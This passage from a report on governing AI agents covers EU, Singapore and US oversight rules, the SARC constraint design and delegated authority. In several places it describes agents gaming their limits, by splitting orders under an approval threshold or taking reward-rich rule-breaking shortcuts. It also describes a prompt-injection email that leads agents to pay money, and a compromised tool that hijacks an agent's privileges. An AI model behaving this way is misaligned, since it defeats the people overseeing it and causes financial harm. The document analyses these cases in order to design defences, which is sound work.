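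Suppose the credit agent handles 1,000 applications a day and escalates 60 to staff because the documents conflict or the score is close to the cut-off. Staff decide those 60, and nobody looks at the other 940.

The wording of Article 14 gives the bank a reasonable defence. It requires that people be able to oversee the system, but not that they approve each output. The lawmakers could have included such a requirement, as they did for biometric identification. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to decide how to organise their staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. In practice, given the approval fatigue in Anthropic's trial, 1,000 reviews a day could easily mean less oversight than 60 careful ones.

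But overseers must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and a queue of exceptions contains only the problems that someone anticipated when writing the escalation rules. If the agent misreads the income of self-employed applicants and gives them confidently low scores, none of those cases will be near the cut-off. The overseers will see 60 sensible escalations a day and conclude that the agent works well. They must also be able to override the agent "in any particular situation", but they can't override a decision in a case they have no way to find. Oversight also has to match the system's autonomy, so an agent that settles 94% of cases alone arguably needs more of it than a tool that only advises a loan officer.

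The second argument seems stronger to the extent that exception review is the only human control. A bank that adds other controls has a much better case. It could let overseers open and reverse any decision, monitor refusal rates by type of applicant, and have staff rework a random sample of the decisions that the agent did not escalate. If the income fault wrongly refused 2% of the 940 applicants, about 19 people a day, a daily sample of 40 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them within five working days, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake. Sampling is unlikely to catch rare errors quickly, since a fault that affected one applicant in a thousand would have only an 18% chance of appearing in that week's samples.

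The bank could also treat every refusal as an exception, since a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, while a wrongful approval mainly loses the bank money. If the agent refuses a fifth of applications, people would have to decide about 200 cases a day. This is expensive, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also supports human review. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people, and where it allows them, it generally gives people the right to human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Refused applicants therefore need a way to reach a person even if nothing in their case triggered an escalation.

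No official guidance settles the matter. The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. The draft is also non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, full human review would not guarantee compliance. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea, even though people often can't tell how a model reached its result and don't always judge its decisions well.

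### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA published its framework on 22 January 2026. It applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether built in-house or bought, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework has four parts: assessing and bounding the risks, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping users to act responsibly.

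IMDA asks organisations to set an agent's limits before any human review. They first consider what the agent can reach, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how much it decides for itself, and then give it only the tools and data its task needs. The supplier-payment agent needs to read invoices and propose transfers, but not to edit the company's list of supplier bank accounts. The credit agent needs the application and the credit file, but not the applicant's messages to the bank's complaints team.

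Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If five agents share one login, the bank can't tell from the log which of them refused a loan. The identity also limits what people can delegate, because they should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who may approve payments of up to $5,000 could not have an agent send $48,000.

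IMDA then spreads responsibility across the organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams design and test them, security staff protect them, and the employees who work with them must use them properly. Contracts should specify what outside suppliers are responsible for. For the credit agent, this would mean deciding before launch whether the bank or the vendor investigates a sudden rise in refusals.

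The organisation defines checkpoints that require human approval. IMDA suggests them for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and behaviour unusual for the agent, and users can set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount. This resembles exception review, except that some types of action need approval even when they pass every automatic check.

On a strict reading, the manufacturer's agent would fail this test, because IMDA lists payments as irreversible actions and the agent makes most of them without human approval. The company could answer that it has set the boundary at $50,000 and at new bank accounts, where the likely losses are, and that having a supervisor approve every routine invoice would bring back approval fatigue. That seems a sensible use of a voluntary framework, provided the company writes down its reasons. The credit agent's design is harder to defend.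 Refusing someone a loan is a high-stakes decision about a person, and a human checkpoint before each refusal would fit the framework better than one reserved for borderline scores.

Version 1.5, the revision of 20 May 2026, kept the framework's four parts. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the additions as new best practices and real case studies, based on industry feedback, on topics including multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* discloses that a law firm contributed some of the additions. These case studies help companies copy arrangements that work, but companies seldom volunteer their failures for a government publication.

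### American bank guidance and the cyber agencies

US bank regulators have so far left AI agents out of their most relevant guidance, which covers how banks should test, document and monitor quantitative models, such as those that score borrowers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised this model-risk guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC, which introduced the revision in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the guidance's scope. Footnote 3 of the guidance contains the same exclusion, according to *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI.

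The next sentence of the footnote, which Roval AI also quotes, still directs banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* likewise argues that existing expectations still apply. Oddly, when a credit agent calls a conventional scoring model, the guidance presumably covers the model but excludes the agent that chooses the model's inputs and acts on the score. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on agentic AI and won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. For now, a US bank has to design its own human review of agents.

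Cybersecurity agencies are more cautious. On 1 May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). *Careful adoption* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. Taken literally, this rules out the credit agent, which handles sensitive data and makes decisions that matter to people, and probably the payment agent as well.

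The same document, however, gives detailed advice on controlling high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, and a person should approve high-impact actions before the agent carries them out. The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but for high stakes they also want a person's approval. They set no monetary threshold, so the manufacturer would have to judge whether a $48,000 payment is high-impact. An uncertain agent should stop and escalate.

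The agencies go into more technical detail on identity than IMDA does. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted register, and systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. Software should check an agent's permissions at every request, since an attacker can exploit a permission that was valid only at start-up. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. They call this automatic software check attestation, but it doesn't include a signed judgment about whether the controls work.

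One of their scenarios closely resembles the manufacturer's case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alert, because the log records every action under the name of a trusted agent. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

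The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies give no figures on how often such attacks happen, but it shows a weakness in relying on the manufacturer's new-account rule. The gate checks the company's records to see whether the company has paid an account before. An attacker who could change those records through the agent could make a new account look like an old one, and the payment would then pass the check without going to the supervisor. The company therefore has to prevent the agent, and every tool it uses, from writing to those records.

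## SARC: where automatic checks sit in the agent's work

The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework leave engineers to work out where in an agent's work the software should run each check. Besanson (2026) offers a way to decide with SARC, a design for agents that use tools. The letters stand for state, action space, reward and constraints. The first three terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Besanson adds constraints as an equal fourth part. A rule such as "never pay a sanctioned supplier" then becomes a test that software runs at a fixed point, instead of a sentence in a prompt or policy document.

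### What the engineer writes down

State is whatever the agent can observe when it chooses an action. In Besanson's sample specification for a purchasing agent, this includes purchase orders no more than 60 seconds old and supplier records no more than 24 hours old. The action space lists the agent's tools and the form each request must take, and it limits a plan to eight steps. Reward is the goal the agent pursues, whether or not it was trained by reinforcement learning. The sample gives 60% of the weight to throughput and 40% to the time each order takes. An agent could raise throughput by placing bad orders, so the specification also needs a measure that would expose this, such as how many orders pass an audit.

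A constraint is a limit that applies no matter how much reward the agent would gain by breaking it. The agent may never break a hard constraint. It may exceed a soft constraint, but with a stated penalty, such as a forced slowdown. An escalation constraint specifies when a person must decide. For the manufacturer's payment agent, the sanctions check is a hard constraint, and the new-account rule is an escalation constraint because a supervisor can approve the payment.

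Each constraint has five fields and an operating point, which fixes how cautious the test is.

| Field | What it records | The new-account rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The law, contract or policy behind the rule | The company's fraud policy |
| Class | Hard, soft or escalation | Escalation |
| Predicate | The test itself | Is this account new for this supplier? |
| Verification point | Where the software runs the test | Before the payment |
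| Response | What happens if the test fires | Hold the payment and ask a supervisor |
| Operating point | Where the test draws the line | Exact match on the account number |

The operating point matters most for tests that use a score, such as a fraud estimate. A stricter threshold blocks more valid orders and misses fewer bad ones. Besanson's illustration assigns a loss of 1 unit to blocking a valid order and 100 units to missing a violation, so it is worth blocking up to 100 extra valid orders to stop one more violation, before counting reviewers' time. The numbers are invented, but a company that has to write down its own will at least notice the trade-off, rather than leave the choice to whichever programmer wrote the check.

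### The four enforcement sites

The Pre-Action Gate runs after the agent proposes an action and before any tool receives it. It can use only the proposal and the state at that moment. All five checks on the manufacturer's $48,000 payment belong here.

The Action-Time Monitor wraps the tool while it runs and can interrupt it. It is suited to checking quantities that build up during an action, such as cost or running time, and results that arrive in a stream. There is almost nothing for it to monitor in a single bank transfer. But if the agent were exporting 40,000 supplier records, the monitor could stop the export at the first record that contained someone's home address.

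After an action finishes, the Post-Action Auditor compares the state before and after it. It can't prevent that action, but it can slow or stop the next one. Besanson has the auditor check a soft limit on spending over 24 hours, because the total depends on which orders went through. A company that wanted a firm limit could calculate the new total at the gate instead, since it already knows the total so far and the amount of the next order.

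The Escalation Router takes cases from the other sites, sends them to the right group of reviewers, holds the action where it can, and records the ruling. If the reviewer refuses the action, the agent makes a new plan. If the reviewer changes it, for example by correcting the payment amount, the new version goes back through the gate so that software can check the change for mistakes such as typing errors.

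| Class | Where the check runs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The gate, or the monitor if the action unfolds over time | Block or abort |
| Soft | The monitor or the auditor | Log or slow down |
| Escalation | The gate if the proposal triggers it, the auditor if the result does | Suspend and ask a person |

Each check should generally run at the earliest site that has enough information. Checking a hard constraint at the auditor would detect the payment to the sanctioned supplier only after the money had gone. A soft constraint can be checked later because it assigns a penalty to the agent's actions.

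A check at the right site still fails if the agent can bypass it. The prompt is the weakest place for a rule, because the model may ignore it. The program that runs the agent is better, but the agent may find a route that the program doesn't cover. A tool that refuses the request is stronger still. The strongest place is infrastructure outside the agent's process, such as the system that grants access to the bank. Besanson allows no hard constraint to exist only in the prompt. The checks should also avoid calling another language model, because that can add tens of seconds to a test that ordinary code finishes in milliseconds, and the second model's answers may vary as the agent's do.

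Besanson recommends introducing SARC in four stages: first the gate, with hard constraints only, then the auditor, then the monitor and human escalation, and finally the rules for agents that delegate to one another. This order would not suit the manufacturer, because at the first stage the system can block a payment but can't refer it to a supervisor. The company would have to either refuse every change of bank account or leave out the new-account rule.

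### Why a penalty cannot replace a block

If a designer replaces a hard constraint with a penalty that reduces the agent's reward for each violation, the agent may still break the rule when doing so gives a higher average reward. Suppose a shortcut earns the agent $1,000 but breaks the law once in 2,000 times, while the safe course earns nothing. With a penalty of $1 million per violation, the shortcut still earns about $500 on average. An agent that maximises its reward therefore takes the shortcut every time, and 10,000 such decisions produce about five violations.

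In general, if the gain is G, the penalty is M and the probability of a violation is ε, the shortcut pays whenever

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, that is, whenever ε < G / (G + M).

With these figures, the agent gains on average from the shortcut if violations are rarer than about one in 1,000. Raising the penalty to $10 million lowers the threshold to about one in 10,000, but the agent will still take the shortcut when violations are rarer than that. Very large penalties also make the reward signal numerically unstable.

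Besanson claims only that such cases exist. A designer who knew that no violation was rarer than one in 2,000 could solve the problem with a $2 million penalty. But designers seldom know the odds of an event that has never happened. A hard block works without those odds, but the company gives up the $1,000 every time, including in the 1,999 cases out of 2,000 that would have been fine. So it makes sense only for outcomes that the company would not accept at any profit. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) reach a similar design from theory. They study constraints that must hold with probability one and argue that the learner needs a signal separate from reward to mark the actions that could break them.

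### Turning Article 14 into a rule

Besanson uses Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the human oversight rule, to show how a legal duty becomes running code.

1. The legal text requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and can disregard, override or reverse its output.
2. Lawyers and the business owner decide what this means for the purchasing agent. They settle on human approval for every order of €50,000 or more, within ten minutes, with no answer counting as a refusal.
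3. An engineer writes this as a test on two fields of the agent's proposal, the tool and the amount.
4. The engineer fills in the remaining fields of the constraint.
5. The gate runs the test on each proposal, the router holds any order that triggers it, and the system logs the result.

The finished constraint looks roughly like this:

```
source:           EU AI Act, Article 14
class:            escalation
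predicate:        tool is create_purchase_order and amount >= 50000
verified at:      Pre-Action Gate
response:         suspend, ask procurement managers, deny after 600 seconds
operating point:  50000 euros
```

The second step requires almost all the legal judgment. Article 14 does not mention €50,000 or ten minutes, and Besanson accepts that lawyers may dispute such readings. Like the manufacturer's payment agent, this agent probably falls outside the article. Where the article does apply, a veto over large orders would not be enough, because it would not help people notice anomalies among small orders.

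The agent could also comply with the rule while defeating its purpose. Designers often give an agent a summary of its constraints so that it wastes less time on proposals that the gate will stop. Besanson considers the summary useful for this, but no substitute for the gate. However, an agent that knows the threshold and is rewarded for throughput might split a €90,000 order into two of €45,000, and both would pass.

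### How many reviewers the queue needs

Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 actions an hour and the rules escalate 3% of them, or 60 cases. A reviewer who takes five minutes per case can clear 12 an hour, so five reviewers can clear exactly 60.

Five reviewers are not enough, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't work ahead during quiet periods. Each rush adds to the queue, and there is no spare capacity to clear it. If the queue starts empty, about twenty cases would be waiting on average after an eight-hour shift, and the backlog would keep growing.

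For larger teams, Besanson uses a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of cases each can clear in an hour, λ is the number that arrive in an hour, and P is the chance that a new case has to wait. With six reviewers, P is about 0.59 and the spare capacity is 72 − 60 = 12 cases an hour, so the average wait is 0.049 hours, or about three minutes. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that most reviews are short but a few are very long. The same assumptions can be used to calculate how many cases would still be undecided after the ten minutes in the purchasing example.

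| Reviewers | Time spent busy | Average wait | Undecided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 83% | 3 minutes | 29% |
| 7 | 71% | 50 seconds | 17% |

The last column shows a problem with Besanson's method, which judges a queue by comparing the time limit with the average wait. Six reviewers easily pass that test, because the average wait is three minutes and the limit is ten. But the review itself takes another five minutes on average, and both times vary. If the company refuses every escalated order that isn't decided in time, it would turn down more than a quarter of them, or somewhat fewer in practice because expired cases leave the queue. About 14% would run over even with unlimited reviewers, so hiring wouldn't solve the problem. Extending the limit to half an hour would cut the share to about 1% with the same six people.

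The queue is also very sensitive to the escalation rules. If tighter rules escalate 4% of actions instead of 3%, 80 cases arrive each hour and the six reviewers fall behind by eight cases an hour. Whoever writes the rules should therefore know that they also affect how many reviewers are needed.

The formula also treats a reviewer's eightieth case of the day like the first, though each of the six reviewers would handle eighty in an eight-hour shift. Anthropic's trial with planted commands suggests that attention fades well before that. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates the consequences using 125 actions proposed by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan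 states that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and don't measure real people, so the percentages are no guide for a real team. But the simulation shows how an extra escalation can use up attention that a more dangerous case needed.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing the agents is often the cheapest option, but the queue formula omits it because the formula treats the arrival rate as fixed.

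### When the window closes

The reversibility window is the time in which someone can still undo an action without the cost growing. For some actions it is very short. The European Payments Council's *A New Era in Payments* (2026) gives the two banks in an instant euro payment nine seconds in total to process it. According to the Czech Ministry of Finance (2024), settlement through the Eurosystem's own service is final and irrevocable. No reviewer can check a payment that quickly, so a doubtful one has to wait at the gate.

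Besanson uses the same term for the ten-minute limit on purchase orders, but that limit only sets how long the company waits for an answer. The order hasn't gone out, so there is nothing to undo. The deadline can be longer when delay does little harm. If the manufacturer's invoice isn't due for two weeks, its $48,000 payment could wait overnight, and very few such cases would expire.

Undoing an action may also achieve less than it appears to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) applies a similar idea by sorting actions into five classes of reversibility. By default, its gate refers actions in the three hardest-to-undo classes to a person. The paper warns that an action may do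 serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so assessing reversibility can't replace judging how bad the harm would be.

If the deadline passes with no answer, SARC denies the action and ends the agent's run. Approving the action by default would remove human review when reviewers were busiest, and an attacker could cause this by flooding the queue. Kaptein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the checking software, arguing that if it goes down, the agents should stop wherever regulation requires the guarantees it provides.

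Wang and Rachev (2026) use queueing theory in *Operating Imperfect AI* and reach a different conclusion. They prove that, to minimise total cost, the software should decide more cases alone as the backlog grows and escalate more when the AI becomes less reliable. Beyond a certain load, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing without limit. Their model assigns a cost to every error and every minute of delay, which is reasonable for a retailer screening small refunds. It doesn't fit a check that the law requires, because a company can't waive a legal duty when it has a backlog.

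SARC's default of denying any action when nobody answers is not always safe. If an agent proposes to freeze a hacked bank account, denial leaves the thief with access. For protective steps that are easy to reverse, it would be better to act first and review afterwards, but SARC makes no exception for them.

### The simulated purchasing department

Besanson tested the design in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, repeated with 50 random seeds. Half the orders were below about €4,900, a few exceeded €50,000, and 13.5% went to first-time suppliers. A hard constraint required approval for large orders, a soft constraint was supposed to trigger a slowdown when spending reached €475,000 within 24 hours, and an escalation rule required review of first-time suppliers. The simulation rewarded the agent for total spending, a deliberately bad incentive that pushed it to break all three rules.

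The four rival systems were an audit after the fact, a filter on the agent's text, fixed workflow rules, and policy-as-code alone. The table gives the average number per 1,000 orders.

| System | Large orders without approval | Orders over the spending threshold | New suppliers without review | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
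| Workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Policy-as-code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC's zero in the first column follows almost by definition. The gate checked every order and the test was always correct, so no large order could get past. Workflow rules and policy-as-code also scored zero.

The difference is in spending, where SARC had 89.5% fewer overages than policy-as-code. Besanson attributes this to the slowdown that SARC applied after any order that crossed the threshold, and expects policy-as-code to do about as well with the same response in the same place. That reading is right, because policy-as-code had no slowdown, so the experiment compared having a response with not having one. SARC's contribution is that filling in its fields requires an engineer to specify a response and where it applies, which makes the engineer less likely to forget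 it.

The drop was also large partly because, without a slowdown, about 94% of orders were over the threshold, which would be unusual in a real purchasing department. Besanson reports that SARC added 21 milliseconds per step. It also escalated 26 more times than policy-as-code, probably because it sent the large orders to people instead of just blocking them. These figures don't include how long the slowdown delayed purchases, which staff waiting for parts would notice.

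A second set of runs tested imperfect enforcement. When the test missed 1% of large orders and enforcement failed 1% of the time, 0.46 large orders per 1,000 went out without approval. When those rates rose to 10% and 5%, 3.66 per 1,000 did, about a seventh of what the after-the-fact audit allowed. This is encouraging because those error rates are high for a gate.

The remaining violations appear to depend on both errors in the enforcement software and how often the agent tries to break the rules, though Besanson concludes that only the errors matter. At the highest error rates, a large order had about a 15% chance of getting past the checks, and 15% of 26.8 is about 4, close to the simulated result. An agent that attempted twice as many large orders would presumably get twice as many through. The runs varied the error rates but not the flow of orders, so they could not have shown this effect.

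### Checking the log against the rules

Every SARC system produces a trace, a log with one entry per action. Each entry records the state before and after the action, the action itself, the constraints tested, the results, and the chain of people and agents behind the request. Specification-trace correspondence means that this log matches the written rules. A short program can check this in four passes, which confirm that the system tested every applicable constraint, that each test ran at a site allowed for its class, that each test that fired led to the declared response, and that each action traces back to someone with authority. The program needs no access to the model or its prompts, and its running time grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of constraints. It found no discrepancies in the 50 simulated SARC runs.

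This would be useful to the manufacturer's finance director, who has to attest each January that the controls worked. An auditor usually examines a sample of payments, whereas this program could cover the whole year. It would provide strong evidence that the automatic checks operated effectively.

It provides hardly any evidence of design effectiveness. If someone enters a threshold of €500,000 instead of €50,000, the system will let a €300,000 order through without approval, and the log will still match the rules. Besanson acknowledges that a system can be auditable against the wrong specification. A correct rule can also go out of date when courts or regulators reinterpret the law, so each rule should have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes.

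The program would miss some failures even when the rules are right. None of the four passes rechecks whether a test gave the correct answer, so an order that a faulty test wrongly allowed would show no violation. The program also reads only the actions in the log. If the agent could pay by company card without passing the gate, there would be no entry to check. Besanson requires that no such route exist, but someone has to confirm this by inspecting the system's connections. The log also doesn't show whether the supervisor phoned the supplier before approving a payment.

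### Rules about sequences and rules that use a model

The split order of €90,000 passes SARC's sample rule because the rule checks one order at a time. Kaptein and colleagues instead write every policy as a function of four things: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a record shared by all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break the policy. Such a policy could add up the day's orders to one supplier and flag the second €45,000 order. The shared record also lets the software enforce a barrier between departments when two agents each hold half of a secret. In practice, the software keeps a short summary instead of rereading the whole history at each step. The summary might record the most sensitive data the agent has touched and whether anyone has approved the task.

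The software then combines the policies into one score, the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Depending on the score, it lets the action pass, steers the agent (for example by adding a hint or asking a person), or blocks the action and ends the task. If ten policies each return 5%, the combined score is 40%, so a company that keeps adding mild policies may end up blocking actions that no single policy would block. Kaptein and colleagues therefore advise only logging a new policy's results before letting it block anything. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated the probabilities. Until someone does, a score of 40% is a measure of concern rather than a 40% chance of a violation, and a company can't use it to set a budget for violations.

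The two designs complement each other because Kaptein and colleagues describe what a check may take into account, while Besanson describes where it runs and what happens afterwards. When a rule comes from a statute, fixed responses are easier to defend than a combined score. A company could therefore use SARC's classes for its legal duties and add policies on sequences of actions where single actions reveal too little.

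Both designs require a check to give the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* relaxes this requirement. Its three pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and it reduces human involvement step by step as an agent proves reliable. Its rules combine fixed tests with a language model's judgment. Payments above a fixed threshold are escalated, but before an agent can run a command that deletes files, the command goes through a fixed test and then a model's assessment. The framework has not been tried in production.

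Some checks need a language model, because fixed code can check the amount of a refund but not whether an email has promised one in vague terms. However, the framework's sample log shows how easy it is to use a model where none is needed. An email agent needs approval "after email is generated", and a language model reads the activity log to decide whether the email has been generated. Ordinary code could have looked up the event with no risk of a wrong answer.

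To keep the audit trail when using a model, Kaptein and colleagues suggest recording the model's verdict as a step in the agent's history and letting a fixed policy act on it. An auditor can then reproduce everything except the verdict. For hard constraints, the fixed policy should let the model add an escalation but never cancel one. An attacker who fooled the model could then at worst remove an extra safeguard, and the fixed test would still stop the payment.

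## The five-plane architecture: delegated authority and evidence

SARC's log check confirms that each action traces back to someone with authority. Determining how much authority that person passed on is harder, particularly when one agent delegates part of its task to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (June 2026), by Krti Tallam of the software company Kamiwaza, addresses this question and specifies the evidence each decision should leave.

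### Why existing permission software falls short

Most companies already run software that decides who may do what. Tallam gives five reasons why it does not suffice for agents.

- It judges one request at a time, so it misses harmful sequences of permitted steps.
- It expects a single requester. When a supervisor instructs a planning agent, which instructs a paying agent, the software usually sees only one of them.
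- It states permissions in absolute terms, with no natural way to express "everything the planner may do, except send email".
- It keeps no history of what the agent did earlier in the session.
- It answers only yes or no.

The missing history is probably the easiest to work around, because a company can store it elsewhere and send a summary with each request. Tallam objects that this harms correctness and speed but gives no measurements. The missing information about requesters is a more serious problem, because the software can't account for people and agents it has no data on. The design keeps existing software for ordinary requests and adds the missing parts around it.

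### One decision, carried out in four places

A plane is a layer of the company's systems. The reasoning plane is new and is the only one that makes decisions. It considers the chain of people and agents behind a request, the agent's plan and what has happened in the session, then sends instructions to four planes that companies already have. For a supplier payment, the network plane opens a connection to the bank, and the identity plane issues a short-lived credential. The endpoint plane checks the machine on which the agent runs, and the data plane limits which invoices the agent can read.

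In most companies each of these layers makes its own decision from partial information, so all four can approve a payment that nobody in the chain had the authority to request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the trade-off. A check close to the model has the most information about the task but the least power to enforce anything, while a check close to the bank account has the most power and the least information. Making the decision in one place and enforcing it in four is a sensible way to get both information and enforcement power.

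If a plane that must confirm an instruction can't do so, the action does not go ahead. For less sensitive actions, a company may act before a slow plane reports and undo the action if the report is bad. The arrangement also concentrates risk in the reasoning plane, because anyone who took it over would control every decision. Tallam acknowledges this and relies on the evidence records to expose such a takeover, which works only if the attacker can't also forge the records.

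### Seven points and six responses

The reasoning plane can step in at seven points in an agent's work:

1. The agent forms a plan.
2. It retrieves information.
3. It selects a tool.
4. It fills in the details, such as the amount and the account.
5. It commits the action, which then takes effect outside.
6. It receives the result.
7. The system seals the evidence record.

The first point is the most valuable, because the software can examine the whole sequence before anything happens. But few of the programs that run agents let outside software inspect a plan, and some agents never write one down. Nearly all of these programs allow a check at the fifth point, so a company would have to start there.

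At each point the software can let the agent continue, refuse, or choose one of six other responses.

| Response | Effect | For a supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the action until a condition is met | Wait while the software rechecks who delegated the task |
| Escalate | Ask a higher authority | A supervisor decides about a new bank account |
| Narrow | Continue with fewer permissions | The agent can read one supplier's invoices instead of all of them |
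| Modify | Rewrite the action | A reference code replaces a full account number |
| Defer | Wait for an event, up to a deadline | Hold the payment until the warehouse confirms delivery |
| Roll back | Return to an earlier state and compensate for completed steps | Cancel a purchase order that the agent has just placed |

Defer works like pause, but it always has a deadline, after which the software reconsiders. Modify needs more care than the others because the agent carries on as if it had chosen the new version itself. For example, if the software cut a $12,000 payment to $10,000, the agent might treat the invoice as settled.

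Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be rolled back. In Tallam's example of a bank agent, transfers are in this group, so a person must approve each one before it goes out. At a busy bank, this would bring back approval fatigue. The design does not specify how to present escalations so that people do not rubber-stamp them.

The five-plane architecture improves on ordinary approval rules in one respect. A rule that requires approval for emails to outsiders will miss an agent that puts the same information in a calendar invitation. Tallam attaches the approval to the permission to send information outside the company, which both tools need. This works if someone has labelled every tool correctly. Tallam also expects the method to stop an agent from splitting a large refund into small credits, but a rule that applies only above a threshold would miss those credits, just as SARC's sample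 rule misses a split order.

### How authority shrinks along a chain

Suppose a supervisor can approve payments of up to $50,000 and asks a planning agent to settle the week's invoices, with a limit of $10,000 per payment. The planner hands the payments to an executing agent that serves several departments and has its own permission to pay up to $25,000. Software that checks only the executing agent's permission would let it pay an $18,000 invoice, although the supervisor limited the planner to $10,000.

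Tallam's design keeps the whole chain, called a composite principal, and allows only what every member of it may do:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is the set of actions open to the person at the start, Kₙ is the set open to the agent about to act, and K* is what that agent may do for this task. In the example, only payments up to $10,000 fall within all three limits. The $18,000 invoice fails the test, but the software can escalate it to the supervisor, whose limit is high enough. If any member of the chain had no permission to make payments at all, the software would refuse outright.

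The planner could not have granted the $25,000 limit, because the software rejects any delegation that exceeds the delegator's own authority. Taking the intersection of permissions matters because a shared agent often has permissions from outside the delegation chain. If all permissions came through the chain, each set would fit inside the one before, and taking the intersection would change nothing.

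Every permission also expires, and nobody can pass on one that outlasts their own. Each delegator signs the link to the next member, so altering a link invalidates the signature. Someone who stole the supervisor's signing key could still create false delegations, but only within the supervisor's authority.

The design handles later cuts in authority less well, because the chain records what each delegator could do at the time of delegation. If the company cuts the supervisor's limit to $5,000 at noon, a $10,000 grant made at 9 a.m. remains valid until it expires. Short expiry times reduce the problem, and other designs address it directly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one that can remove a single link while keeping a shared agent available to everyone who has another valid route to it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) ties each delegation to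 an original grant that the company can revise or withdraw while the work is under way. It also proves that delegation can't increase authority if a checkpoint verifies the credential at every step.

Limits on authority can stop some attacks that begin with a malicious message. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to make a payment. The agent passes these instructions to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment. With the full delegation chain, the read-only limit would have applied to the finance agent too. But if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, a fake one for $9,000 would have been within everyone's limits. Surapani and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to define a task in a way that is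 precise enough for software and still understandable to users.

### When the steps are permitted but the sequence is not

The executing agent may read the manufacturer's price agreements and may email suppliers, but doing both in one session could reveal one supplier's prices to a competitor. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calls this unsafe composition. In Tallam's design, a session rule could prevent it by narrowing the agent's permissions as soon as it reads an agreement:

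```
when:    agent reads a confidential price agreement
then:    narrow
remove:  permission to send information outside the company
until:   end of session
```

By the time the agent tries to send the email, it no longer has permission to do so, or to send a calendar invitation or share a file. The drawback is that it also can't write to the right supplier about an incorrect price, so a colleague has to. The rule also lapses when the session ends, so if the agent saved the prices in its notes, a later session could start with those notes and full permissions. The record shared by all agents that Kaptein and colleagues propose would help if it tracked where the notes came from.

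### Duties that follow from a permission

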